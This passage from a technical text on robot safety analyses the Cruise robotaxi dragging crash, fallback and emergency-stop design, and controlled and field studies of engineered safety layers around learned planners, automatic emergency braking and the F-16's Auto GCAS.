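On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran her over, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Most of the public detail comes from two reports that the companies commissioned, a technical report by the consultancy Exponent and a legal report by Quinn Emanuel. The legal report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, does not cover the safety of the vehicles. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines the two into one timeline and recommends assuming that they present Cruise as favourably as possible. The reports and the California DMV, which licensed the cars, agree on the main point, that the car stopped completely and then moved again, travelling about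 20 feet (6 metres).

The taxi hit her at 30 km/h. According to Koopman, braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds earlier, would have avoided the impact. But after the Nissan struck her, the software lost track of her and classified her correctly only occasionally. The taxi braked because its sensors registered occupied space ahead, too late to avoid hitting her. It stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, started moving again a twentieth of a second later, and dragged her at up to 12 km/h.

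This second movement was a fallback. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that software chose the car's response to a collision based on features such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. In many cases the car pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stayed put. Here the software wrongly identified a side impact, so the car pulled over. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, but Carrier Management (2024) reports from Exponent's analysis that the software had also misjudged the car's location.

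Such a manoeuvre aims for a stopped state that the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal, because the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Moving a damaged car out of traffic is often sensible, but it's dangerous if somebody is under the car.

A fallback therefore needs a contract too. The contract for the pull-over might require, before it starts, that the software has located everyone who was near the car before the impact and that none of them can be underneath it. While the car moves, each wheel must turn at the rate that matches the car's speed, and any mismatch must stop the car at once. The Cruise taxi would have failed the first condition because it had lost track of a person directly in front of it. It did monitor its wheels, but it came to its final stop five seconds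 after the first wheel spin.

If the conditions for a fallback aren't met, the robot needs another one, and the last fallback must require almost no information. For a car that has just hit something, the last fallback is usually to stay where it is and call for help. Cruise's remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. Waiting for them would have briefly blocked a lane. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise taxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. If so, this is another case of engineers weakening a safety measure to avoid needless stops.

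Staying still can be harmful, as it was when the pick primitive's fingers closed on somebody's hand. When the taxi finally stopped, one of its tyres was on the woman's leg. Emergency crews still asked for the car to stay in place until they could free her, because moving it could have injured her further.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 driverless systems and wrote an update that would have kept the taxi stationary on 2 October. When it filed the recall, it had installed the update only on its supervised test fleet, and it planned to update the driverless cars before they returned to the road. Cruise estimated that with the old software, a collision of this type with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would mean one such collision every three and a half months to three years. Testers are unlikely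 to meet a case like this by chance, so they have to look for it by asking what would happen if each condition the fallback depends on were false.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

The Cruise taxi could have stood still. A parked car needs no power to stay upright, and neither does a wheeled robot or an arm bolted to a bench. Emergency stops on industrial machines rely on this. They cut power to the motors, either at once or after a controlled stop, and spring-loaded brakes then hold the joints.

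A humanoid stays upright by correcting its balance many times a second. If someone cuts the power, its joints go limp and it collapses. Brakes that lock the joints don't solve the problem, because a robot that freezes mid-step can't correct its balance and can still topple.

A rough calculation shows how much harm the fall could do. Suppose the robot weighs 70 kilograms, its centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor, and it ends up lying flat with its centre of mass at 15 centimetres. The fall releases

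E = mgh = 70 · 9.8 · 0.75 ≈ 515 joules

That is about 4,000 times the energy the arm in the pick example has at its speed limit. If the robot is 1.7 metres tall and falls like a stiff pole from a 5-degree lean, it reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds, and its head lands at about 7 metres per second. With limp joints it would crumple, which is probably gentler but harder to predict.

The robot could hit anyone within 1.7 metres as it falls, and someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.9 metres in those 1.2 seconds. For an emergency stop to be harmless, the robot would therefore have to stay about 3.6 metres from people, and few kitchens are large enough for that.

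One alternative is a controlled kneel, in which the robot lowers itself before its motors switch off. With the centre of mass at 50 centimetres, a fall from kneeling releases less than half as much energy as a fall from standing. But kneeling requires working motors, balance sensors and a balance controller. In a robot like Figure's Helix 02, a neural network has replaced the hand-written balance code, so the kneel may also fail if that network caused the emergency. Engineers could add a separate, simpler kneeling controller with its own sensors and battery, but they would have to show that it can take over from any posture the network might leave the robot in.

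A wheeled base with a humanoid upper body avoids most of this, since it can simply brake. It can still tip over if it brakes too hard. With the centre of mass 60 centimetres up and 25 centimetres behind the front wheels, it starts to tip at

b = 9.8 · 0.25/0.6 ≈ 4.1 m/s²

which leaves plenty of room above the 1.5 m/s² in the driving examples. An outstretched arm with a heavy pan would reduce that room, which is another reason for go_to to require a folded arm. The price of wheels is that the robot can't climb stairs or step over a toy on the floor.

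Safety standards for robots that need power to stay upright have been slow to develop. ISO's separate standard for robots that balance actively, ISO 25785-1, was still a draft in 2025. It covers only industrial robots, so humanoids in homes would need further rules even after it takes effect.

Public records of humanoid incidents are sparse and rarely establish a cause. A widely shared video from May 2025 shows a Unitree H1, a Chinese humanoid, hanging from a small crane and suddenly thrashing its arms and legs while two men back away. A software error, a faulty sensor or a wrong command could all look like this, so the video can't show which premise failed. In November 2025, Figure's former head of product safety sued the company, alleging that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had malfunctioned and gashed a steel refrigerator door. Figure disputed his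 account, and one side's claims in an employment dispute are weaker evidence than the NTSB's reconstruction of the Tempe crash from logged data.

### When both layers use the same data

In the San Francisco accident, one weakness in sensing contributed to two errors. The software braked late because it had lost track of the woman. It then misjudged the impact because, as Koopman explains, collision detection relied on the same kind of tracking data from the last moments before contact. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* quotes Exponent's finding that the lidar sensors serving the collision detection system had only her raised leg in view. The fallback was supposed to help after a driving error, but it was most likely to fail when the driving software had already lost track of someone.

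The car had better evidence from a side camera, which recorded her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. The dragging ended because her body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel spin. The software registered the slip, entered a restricted mode and slowed the car to a stop. Koopman reports that without this, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres). Nobody had designed the wheel sensors to detect people, but they helped because they didn't depend on the object tracking.

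Engineers can estimate how much a second layer adds. Suppose the planner and the safety layer each miss a person with probability p, and a fraction β of those misses have a shared cause, such as glare on a camera they both use. The probability that both miss the person is then roughly

P = βp + (1 − β)²p²

If each layer misses one person in 100 (p = 0.01) and the misses are independent, both layers miss one person in 10,000. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, both miss about 11 in 10,000. If all the misses do, both miss 100 in 10,000, the same as one layer alone. Even a shared fraction of 1% roughly doubles the risk relative to full independence, so engineers often gain more by separating the two layers than by improving either one.

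A kitchen robot is close to the worst case when its language model and safety filter both use the same camera and object detector. The filter helps when the planner has the right data and makes a bad decision, but it does almost nothing to protect a toddler the detector misses. AEGIS adds its own recognition step, but both it and the VLA it protects need a usable camera image.

A second type of sensor helps only if it fails in different circumstances from the first. RHINO's laser scanners and sonar worked on different principles, yet both could miss a glass case. A bumper strip would detect the glass only on contact, so it could limit the force of a collision but not prevent one. The software must differ too, because if both sensors feed a single program that discards an object's history whenever its classification changes, as Uber's did, the extra data may be lost as well.

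Independent layers also cause more needless stops. If two layers can each stop the robot alone, and each does so wrongly once every ten hours, the robot stops needlessly about once every five hours. Engineers could instead install three sensors and have the robot brake only when at least two detect a person. If each sensor independently misses 1% of people, at least two will miss the same person about three times in 10,000. That is worse than two layers that can each brake alone, but far better than one, and a single faulty sensor no longer stops the robot. However, the robot has to carry and power a third sensor, which someone has to keep calibrated.

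*Safety-rated* hardware addresses a different problem, component failure. It typically has two channels that check each other and cut power to the motors when they disagree. A common requirement for industrial robots, performance level d, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, or about 114 years of continuous use. A certified laser scanner can cost several thousand dollars, and engineers have to repeat part of the assessment when they change the safety functions. These costs are routine for a factory but make up a large share of the price of a household robot.

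Certified parts alone would probably not have prevented either accident. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash, and Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the Cruise taxi. Both systems largely worked as designed, in situations the designs didn't handle. Similarly, a certified scanner at ankle height can't detect the edge of a tabletop even when it works perfectly. To protect the arm as well as the wheels, engineers would need to add sensors covering the space the arm moves through, but in a kitchen that space is full of things the arm is supposed to touch.

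## Controlled tests with and without the engineered layer

To measure how the engineered layer affects collisions, researchers have to keep the planner, the robot and the situations the same and change only the layer. If a robot with hand-written primitives has fewer collisions than one that a VLA controls, the primitives may be the reason, but that robot may also be slower, have better cameras or work in an emptier room.

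The simulated trials in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) are a good model for controlled tests. The researchers ran each combination of planner and filter through the same 100 trials in each scene, matching the start, the goal, the person and the person's path across combinations. They counted every failed trial as zero clearance, so a filter couldn't raise the average distance from people by keeping the robot still in a corner.

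The test must also use a *closed-loop simulation*, in which the robot's actions change what it encounters next. If engineers only replay a recording, they can compare the planner's choices with a human's, but they can't find out what would have happened after a bad choice.

### SafetyNet

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compared a self-driving car's learned planner with and without an engineered layer. The planner is old, but only the layer changed between tests. The planner is a neural network trained to imitate 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. It takes in the positions of nearby road users, the lanes, the traffic lights and the route, and outputs a path with a speed at every point.

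An engineered layer then checks whether the car can physically follow the path, whether the path breaks a traffic rule, and whether it comes too close to where a separate module predicts other road users will be. If the path passes, the car follows it. If it fails, the layer generates alternatives along the lane that hold a speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same checks and picks

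τ = argmin ‖τ̄ − τᵢ‖

where τ̄ is the planner's path and τᵢ are the remaining alternatives. The car therefore follows the acceptable path closest to the one the planner wanted. For example, the network sometimes treated a bus as if it were the size of a car and planned a path that would have clipped it. The layer replaced that path with one that missed the bus.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | Planner with the layer | Change |
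|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Sudden braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

The car counted as passive when it had fallen behind the human driver in the recording and was at least 5 m/s slower. The planner alone was already passive 214 times per 1,000 miles, so the layer made an existing problem worse. The 40% drop in close calls probably understates the benefit, because an event counted as a close call only if there was no collision, and some prevented collisions may have become close calls. Collisions and close calls together fell by 70%.

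Vitelli and colleagues also trained planners on 5, 50 and 150 hours of driving. Those trained on less than 50 hours drove erratically and collided far more often. With the layer on, all the planners had close to zero collisions. This is the study's best evidence for the layering argument, under which the bound on collisions shouldn't depend on how good the planner is.

### How far the SafetyNet figures reach

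The simulation counted a collision whenever the car came within 5 centimetres of a road user, a stationary obstacle or the edge of the road. Leaving the road surface was one of the main reasons the layer intervened, so part of the 95% may come from keeping the car off the kerb. Vitelli and colleagues don't report collisions with the kerb separately from collisions with people.

The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and could change only their speed. They could brake for a badly driven car, which hides some of the planner's mistakes. But they couldn't swerve, so some of the simulated collisions might not have happened on a real street. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

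A more serious limitation is that the simulator rebuilt each scene from the output of the car's own perception software. Any pedestrian the software missed is absent from the simulation, so the simulated car can't hit them. The results therefore support premise 2 of the layering argument, that the engineered part avoids collisions when its conditions hold, but they can't show whether premise 3, correct sensing, is true.

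One simulated failure exposed a problem with premise 4. The planner had taken the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. Every path up to then had passed the checks, but the last one left the car with no alternative that kept a comfortable distance.

Vitelli and colleagues don't state how many miles they simulated, which also matters. They set aside 80 hours of driving for testing. If they simulated all of it once at an average of 15 miles per hour, the car drove 1,200 miles and had about 110 collisions without the layer and five or six with it. The true rate with the layer could then be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10 collisions per 1,000 miles. Even 10 would be a reduction of almost 90%, so the layer clearly reduces collisions in simulation.

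The team then drove the system for more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a 150-mile test would have 0.69 collisions on average, and about half of such tests would have none. A test without any collisions would rule out only rates above about 20 per 1,000 miles. Vitelli and colleagues don't report the number of collisions, and a safety driver could have taken over before one happened. So the road test shows that the system can cope with city traffic, but it doesn't confirm the simulated rate.

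They also didn't repeat the drive with the layer switched off, because at the simulated rate for the planner alone, they would have expected about 14 collisions.

### Automatic braking on a real robot

A small indoor robot can collide without hurting anyone, so researchers can also test it without the engineered layer. Srouji, Thomas and colleagues (2022) did this in *SAFER* with a two-wheeled, self-balancing robot that carried a laser scanner, plus ultrasonic sensors to detect glass. Its emergency brake triggers when an obstacle on its current path is within its stopping distance, which is the last moment when it can still stop in time.

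In one comparison, an expert human drove the robot for an hour in each condition, with 14 collisions when there was no safety layer and 4 with automatic braking. Srouji and colleagues report a 64% reduction, but these counts give 71%. With so few collisions, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 9% to 93%. The planner also wasn't held fixed, because a human never drives exactly the same way twice and may drive more boldly knowing the robot will brake automatically.

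The robot had 3 collisions with a policy learned by trial and error and 2 with the dynamic window approach, the engineered method that discards speeds from which the robot couldn't stop in time. A difference of one collision is far too small to show which is safer.

Another comparison kept the planner fixed. A navigation program with no collision avoidance drove the robot toward a series of goals, and 26% of the attempts ended in a collision. Adding a braking layer reduced this to 8%, and adding the dynamic window approach instead reduced it to 4%. These percentages would be consistent with 13, 4 and 2 collisions in 50 attempts per method. Both layers made the robot drive more slowly and less smoothly.

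Srouji and colleagues' own method combined the learned policy with the engineered search and did better than either alone. The policy suggests a correction, and the dynamic window search examines only speeds and turning rates near it, so it checks 1% as many candidates. They trained the policy on the real robot by penalising it each time the emergency brakes triggered, so it could learn from near misses instead of crashes. But like the original dynamic window approach, the system treats every obstacle as stationary.

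### When the layer is a learned prediction

In *Safe Planner*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) also kept the planner, GPT-4V, fixed, but the part they switched on and off was a neural network. It predicts from the scene how many collisions each skill would cause with each object. Software turns these predictions into a ranking in words, for example that picking up the bowl is safest and picking up the apple is second safest, and adds it to the planner's prompt.

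In simulations of six settings, with 100 runs each, the predictions cut the average number of collisions per run by 20% to 46%. In the hardest setting, the average fell from 10.59 to 6.21. Success rates changed little. When the researchers used a version of the network that had failed to learn the task, the average was about 10.5, the same as without predictions.

Another weakness of a ranking is that some action always comes first. If every available grasp would knock something over, the planner still receives one of them as the safest, whereas an engineered check could reject them all.

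On a real arm, the researchers scored one point for each bystander object the robot moved and two for each one it tipped over, and averaged ten runs per setting:

| Objects on the table | Score without predictions | Score with predictions | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0% | 70% |

The predictions clearly helped. In one example, the planner moved a tomato can off a strawberry box before lifting the box, instead of pulling the box out from under it. But the arm used hand-written skills in both conditions, and without the predictions those skills moved or toppled several objects per run. The skills evidently lacked a start condition like the clearance rule in the contract for pick.

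Learned safety checks that block movements have also had mixed results. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), filters that worked from images reduced collisions on two tasks, but the robot still collided in 46% to 72% of runs. *CoFreeVLA* (2026) tested a learned risk estimate for two arms, with 30 trials on each of five tasks. Without the estimate, the model's collision rate was 62%. Blocking risky movements reduced collisions but left the arms with no way to resume. Adding a recovery step reduced collisions further and increased success.

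### Tests from 2026

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) reports one of the cleanest recent tests on a physical robot. A large model reads the camera image and the instruction, and passes a short list of numbers to a small network. The small network uses these numbers and distances from a laser scanner to choose the action. Because each number must lie between −1 and 1, verification software can examine the small network for every possible list, including lists based on hallucinations. The software marks the inputs for which the small network's choices are safe. For all other inputs, an engineered shield checks each action and replaces the unsafe ones.

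The verification is statistical, so a small share ρ of the inputs it marks as safe may not be. Corsi and colleagues prove that the rate of unsafe actions is at most

ρ · d · μ

where μ is the share of all inputs marked as safe and d is how many times more often than average the robot meets its most common inputs. With ρ = 0.001, d = 50 and μ = 0.9, the limit is 4.5%, far above the 0.1% that ρ alone suggests. As with imperfect contracts, the bound depends on where the planner takes the robot.

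The physical robot collided in 5 of 18 episodes with the shield off and in none of 18 with it on. The shield changed 7.8% of the actions. The robot succeeded in 11 episodes either way, so the shield apparently turned collisions into harmless failures rather than successes. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in 20, but the true collision rate with the shield on could still be as high as about 15%. The scanner data are also sparse, with 11 distances spread over 180 degrees. If each distance measures a single direction, the gaps between them are about 31 centimetres wide at a range of one metre, easily wide enough to miss a chair leg.

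*Successful but Unsafe* (2026) provides a reason for giving such a layer its own sensor data. The researchers tested whether the scores that navigation models assign to their own actions can be used to predict which steps will end in a collision. When a step that ended in a collision was paired with one that didn't, using the scores identified the collision 48% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using depth measurements identified it 71% to 85% of the time. These figures exclude places where the robot had already got stuck. The resulting guard replaces a forward step with a collision-free turn if the depth data or the robot's recent movements suggest a collision.

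*LIBERO-Safety* compares different planners rather than testing the same planner with and without an engineered layer, so its results are less direct. In one group of tasks, the arm had to work around a human hand holding an unfamiliar object. The best VLA, π0.5, collided in 10% of runs and succeeded in 51.3%. CuRobo, an engineered motion planner, never collided and succeeded in 87%. But CuRobo received privileged information about the scene from the simulator, so its results show how an engineered planner performs when premise 3 is guaranteed to hold.

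CuRobo also generated the collision-free demonstrations used to train π0.5. When the researchers instead trained it on demonstrations without obstacles, it collided in 60.3% of runs. If the two sets of tests are comparable, the safer training data cut collisions by more than 80%, about as much as a good filter, so an engineered layer is not the only way to reduce collisions. But the model trained on the safer data still collided in about one run in ten, and this training sets no limit on the model's actions.

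LIBERO-Safety also tested a filter on a real arm that had to move a bowl past a fragile bottle. The arm knocked the bottle over without the filter and went around it with the filter. The paper doesn't report the number of trials. The filter is allowed to break its distance rule, at a penalty, when obeying would require too large a correction, so it doesn't provide a hard guarantee.

### What the tests count as a collision

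The measured reduction in collisions depends partly on how collisions are counted. In simulation, Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter cut collisions by 58% when they counted every episode in which the hazard moved. When they counted only recorded contact between robot and hazard, collisions fell by 76%, from 53.9% to 13.2% of episodes.

Wilkinson and colleagues excluded contacts that the simulator recorded when the visible shapes didn't overlap. This is reasonable, but it removed 59% of the contacts recorded with their filter and only 11% of those recorded without it. If the same shares apply to whole episodes, the filter reduces collisions by 89% under their rule and by about 75% if every recorded contact counts, which is a large improvement either way.

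*EvoPlan* (2026) tested two planners on a robot moving among simulated people, each in 1,839 episodes with a shield and 1,839 without, and sorted the collisions by cause. The shield cut collisions that stopping would have prevented by at least 82%. Collisions with people who crossed the robot's path from the side or from behind form a separate category, because the robot had much less time to react to them. A category for people who walk into a standing robot stayed empty because the simulator records a collision only when the robot attempts a blocked move.

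### The comparisons side by side

The rows below use different units, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The AEGIS row uses the tests in which the arm could also rotate its hand. In the row for Huang and colleagues, π0.5 learned only from ordinary demonstrations and had to put a sponge into a basket.

| System | Layer | Setting | Collisions without it | Collisions with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
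| SafetyNet, Vitelli and colleagues | Rule checks and fallback path | Simulated driving | 91.5 per 1,000 miles | 4.6 per 1,000 miles | 29.5% more passiveness |
| SAFER, Srouji and colleagues | Automatic braking only | Real indoor robot, human driver | 14 in an hour | 4 in an hour | Slower, jerkier driving in the tests with goals |
| Safe Planner, Li and colleagues | Learned collision prediction | Real arm, 10 runs per setting | Score of 2.0 to 4.2 per run | Score of 0.2 to 1.0 per run | Extra steps to clear obstacles |
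| AEGIS | Control barrier function for the gripper | Simulated arm | 82.9% of episodes | 31.1% of episodes | Success on long tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Control barrier functions for gripper, wrist and forearm | Real arm | 11 of 16 episodes | 3 of 16 episodes | Completed tasks fell from 13 to 11 |
| Huang and colleagues | Filter built like AEGIS | Real arm | 20 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 runs | Success fell from 30% to 5% |
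| Corsi and colleagues | Shield around a verified network | Real wheeled robot | 5 of 18 episodes | 0 of 18 episodes | No change in success (61.1%) |

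## What accident records show

Researchers can't reasonably switch off a safety layer on public roads to test its effect, so they look for comparisons in accident records. In the best field comparisons, the planner is a human. In a car with *automatic emergency braking*, the driver decides where to go and how fast, and an engineered routine brakes when its sensors detect an imminent crash. Manufacturers sold many models both with and without this system, so researchers can compare cars that differ in little else.

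### Emergency braking in otherwise similar cars

Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared police-reported crashes per insured vehicle in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014. Some of the cars only warned the driver. Others braked by themselves without a warning, but only at speeds up to 19 mph (31 km/h), and a third group had both a warning and a brake that worked at higher speeds:

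| System | Running into the car ahead | The same, with injuries | Being hit from behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | −27% | −20% | −13% |
| Low-speed braking only | −43% | −45% | −12% |
| Warning and braking | −50% | −56% | +20% |

If the groups are comparable, the warning alone prevented about a quarter of the crashes, and the brake then prevented nearly a third of the rest.

But other drivers ran into the cars with the full system 20% more often, probably because those cars sometimes brake when the driver behind doesn't expect it. Suppose a car without the system hits others as often as others hit it. Then 100 crashes of each kind would become 50 and 120, and the total would fall by only 15%. Premise 5, that the fallback is harmless, is evidently false for some of these stops. The problem should shrink as more of the cars behind get automatic brakes too.

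Other drivers rear-end cars with the low-speed brake 12% less often, although the brake has no obvious way to prevent those crashes. Perhaps people who pay for safety options also drive more carefully, in which case part of every reduction in the table is due to how the buyers drive.

Two other studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gave similar results. General Motors cars with a collision warning and automatic braking had 43% fewer front-to-rear crashes than the same models without them, and 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries, according to *Need More Evidence Auto Emergency Braking Saves Lives?* For pickups, Fortune (2022) reports 43% fewer front-to-rear crashes and 42% fewer with injuries.

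The largest study comes from PARTS, a partnership between car manufacturers and the US road-safety regulator. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. Cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49.1% less often. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with at least a moderate injury, but 41.8% for those with a serious or fatal injury.

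PARTS suggests that the worst crashes often involve extreme speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems weren't designed for. Braking that starts a fixed time before impact can prevent a crash at town speeds but only make it less severe at motorway speeds. For example, if a car starts braking at 8 m/s² one second before it would hit a stationary vehicle, it stops in time from 50 km/h, but from 110 km/h it still hits the vehicle at about 76 km/h.

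The reduction is larger with newer systems. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) estimates it at 46% for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023.

### What the 49% assumes

The police reports don't say how far each car drove, so PARTS needed another measure of exposure. It used crashes in which somebody else ran into the car from behind, on the assumption that these depend on how much a car drives and have nothing to do with its own brakes. If S is the number of times a group of cars ran into the vehicle ahead and C the number of times another vehicle ran into them, the reduction is

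1 − (S₁/C₁) / (S₀/C₀)

where 1 stands for cars with the system and 0 for cars without it. Suppose each group gets hit from behind 1,000 times. If the cars without the system run into others 1,000 times and the cars with it 500 times, the reduction is 50%. PARTS then adjusts for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

The assumption conflicts with the last column of Cicchino's table. If emergency braking makes a car 20% more likely to get hit from behind, C₁ is 20% too large, and a measured reduction of 49.1% corresponds to a true one of about 39%. PARTS defends the method by citing comparisons with recorded mileage. Cicchino's 50% is very close to PARTS's figure and doesn't depend on the assumption, because she counted crashes per insured vehicle. So the bias may be smaller than 20%, but the estimate isn't precise enough to justify a decimal place.

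Another error makes the PARTS estimate too low. PARTS had data on what the factory had installed in each car, but not on whether the driver had switched the brake off. If one driver in ten had done so, the reduction with the brake switched on would be about 55%.

Drivers switching a system off probably matters more for lane-keeping systems. Lane departure warnings alone had no clear effect on how often cars ran off the road. Adding automatic steering corrections cut these crashes by about 5%, and those causing at least a moderate injury by 9 to 11%. PARTS notes that drivers use lane keeping less than the other systems, so the effect may be small partly because drivers find it annoying and switch it off.

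### Pedestrians and the dark

Emergency braking protects pedestrians much less reliably. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) found that cars that brake automatically for pedestrians had 25 to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. It found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or while the car was turning.

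PARTS measured a reduction of only 8.5% in crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, with a plausible range of 3.6 to 13.2%. This estimate is valid only if cars with pedestrian braking get hit from behind as often as the cars in the comparison group. If they get hit 9% more often, the reduction disappears.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Cicchino compared versions of the same model, while PARTS compared all cars with pedestrian braking to all cars without it. Many of the cars without it had ordinary emergency braking, which may occasionally have stopped for a pedestrian. Cicchino also got nearly the same answer from two methods, one based on insured vehicles and one on crashes the system shouldn't affect. Her design better isolates the effect of pedestrian braking, so 25% is probably the better estimate for the models she studied, though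 it would be rash to apply it to every car on the road.

The missing benefit in the dark is to be expected from premise 3, correct sensing, because the brakes are just as strong at night but a camera picks up much less. In closed-course tests by AAA (2025), the American motoring association, cars avoided none of the night-time collisions with a pedestrian dummy in 2019 and 60% in 2025. The results varied a lot between models. It will take years to learn from field data how much of this improvement reaches real streets, because the newest cars have had the least time to be in crashes.

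### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

The other close comparison is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of an F-16 just before it would hit the ground. According to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often while disoriented or unconscious.

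Air & Space Forces Magazine describes how the system works. Before take-off, the pilot loads a map of the terrain. In flight, the software locates the aircraft using satellite and inertial navigation. It constantly predicts the path of one fixed recovery, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up (five times the force of gravity), and compares this path with the highest ground ahead. The software starts the recovery just before it would become impossible.

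Earlier systems had relied on altitude, which is a poor guide. In a 5 g pull-up, roughly 4 g is left to bend the flight path after supporting the aircraft's weight. At 250 m/s, the jet then follows a circle with a radius of about

r = v²/(4g) = 250²/39 ≈ 1,600 metres

and loses r(1 − cos γ) of height, where γ is the dive angle. That is about 210 metres from a 30-degree dive and 800 metres from a 60-degree dive. A limit of 800 metres would interrupt every shallow pass, while a limit of 210 metres would let the steep dive end in a crash. The Nav2 stop zone had the same flaw, since a fixed distance suits only one speed.

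Developers also had to keep the system from getting in the pilot's way. In test flights towards the ground, they found that pilots don't like to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so they set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. A pilot who is in control rarely gets that close, so the system takes away almost no flexibility. This is a much better trade-off than most robot filters offer, but it depends on knowing exactly how the jet will respond and on terrain that doesn't move, whereas a toddler in a kitchen is unpredictable and moves around.

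Before Auto GCAS, the Air Force had tried six systems that only warned the pilot. Amy Burns, who managed the programme, told the magazine that the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed. An alarm can't help an unconscious pilot, and early alarms annoyed other pilots so much that they ignored the alarms or switched them off. Drivers are usually conscious, which may be why the warning in Cicchino's study still had some effect.

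Air Combat Command describes one rescue in which a student blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. His instructor, watching from another jet, knew the student couldn't wake up in time. With less than four seconds left, the F-16 rolled upright, pulled a 5 g climb and levelled off.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. Each of these cases is stronger evidence than a typical near miss, because the system acts only when the pilot has almost no time left. A few may not have been rescues, though. The first pilot counted as saved was conscious and pulled harder than the automatic recovery, so he might have escaped without it.

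Twelve rescues are weaker evidence of how often the system fails. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that it can prevent 98% of these crashes. Even if no F-16 with a working system had ever hit the ground, 12 successes out of 12 would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%. A better test would compare ground crashes per flight hour before and after the system arrived. Before it entered service, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force had lost 87 F-16s and 69 lives in ground crashes since 1979, or between two and three aircraft a year.

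The recovery can also cause a different accident, because pulling up may put the jet in another aircraft's path. Mid-air collisions account for 24% of F-16 operational losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The laboratory therefore built a second system with nine avoidance manoeuvres, and then had to ensure that neither system would steer an aircraft into the danger the other was meant to prevent. Premise 5 is harder to satisfy when a robot has separate fallbacks for two hazards.

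### Learned pilots in the X-62A

A human does the planning in the F-16, but the Air Force and the research agency DARPA have also flown learned agents on a real jet. Defense News (2024) reports that the agents began in simulated dogfights, where they beat human pilots five times out of five. They had not yet learned the safety rules, including those that stop a pilot from breaking the aircraft. Test flights on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, followed in December 2022. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks.

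Edwards Air Force Base counts 21 test flights and says the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI agents off but never had to take over. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that, according to DARPA, the agents broke none of the training rules.

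The 21 flights are an impressive demonstration but rather weak evidence about accident rates. Even with no violations in those flights, the true violation rate could be about one flight in eight. The engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way, so the flights didn't all test the same system. The clean record has at least two possible explanations. The agents may have learned to fly safely, or the engineered limits may have kept their mistakes from causing violations. A count of how often the limits took effect would help to separate the two.

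The flights do show that an engineered layer can also speed up testing. The X-62A has a "safety trip" system, and an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory says that its design lets the team update an agent and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. When the protection doesn't depend on the agent, engineers don't have to prove each new version safe before trying it. This would also help robot developers who retrain their models every few weeks, even if the layer prevented no collisions.

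### From human drivers to learned planners

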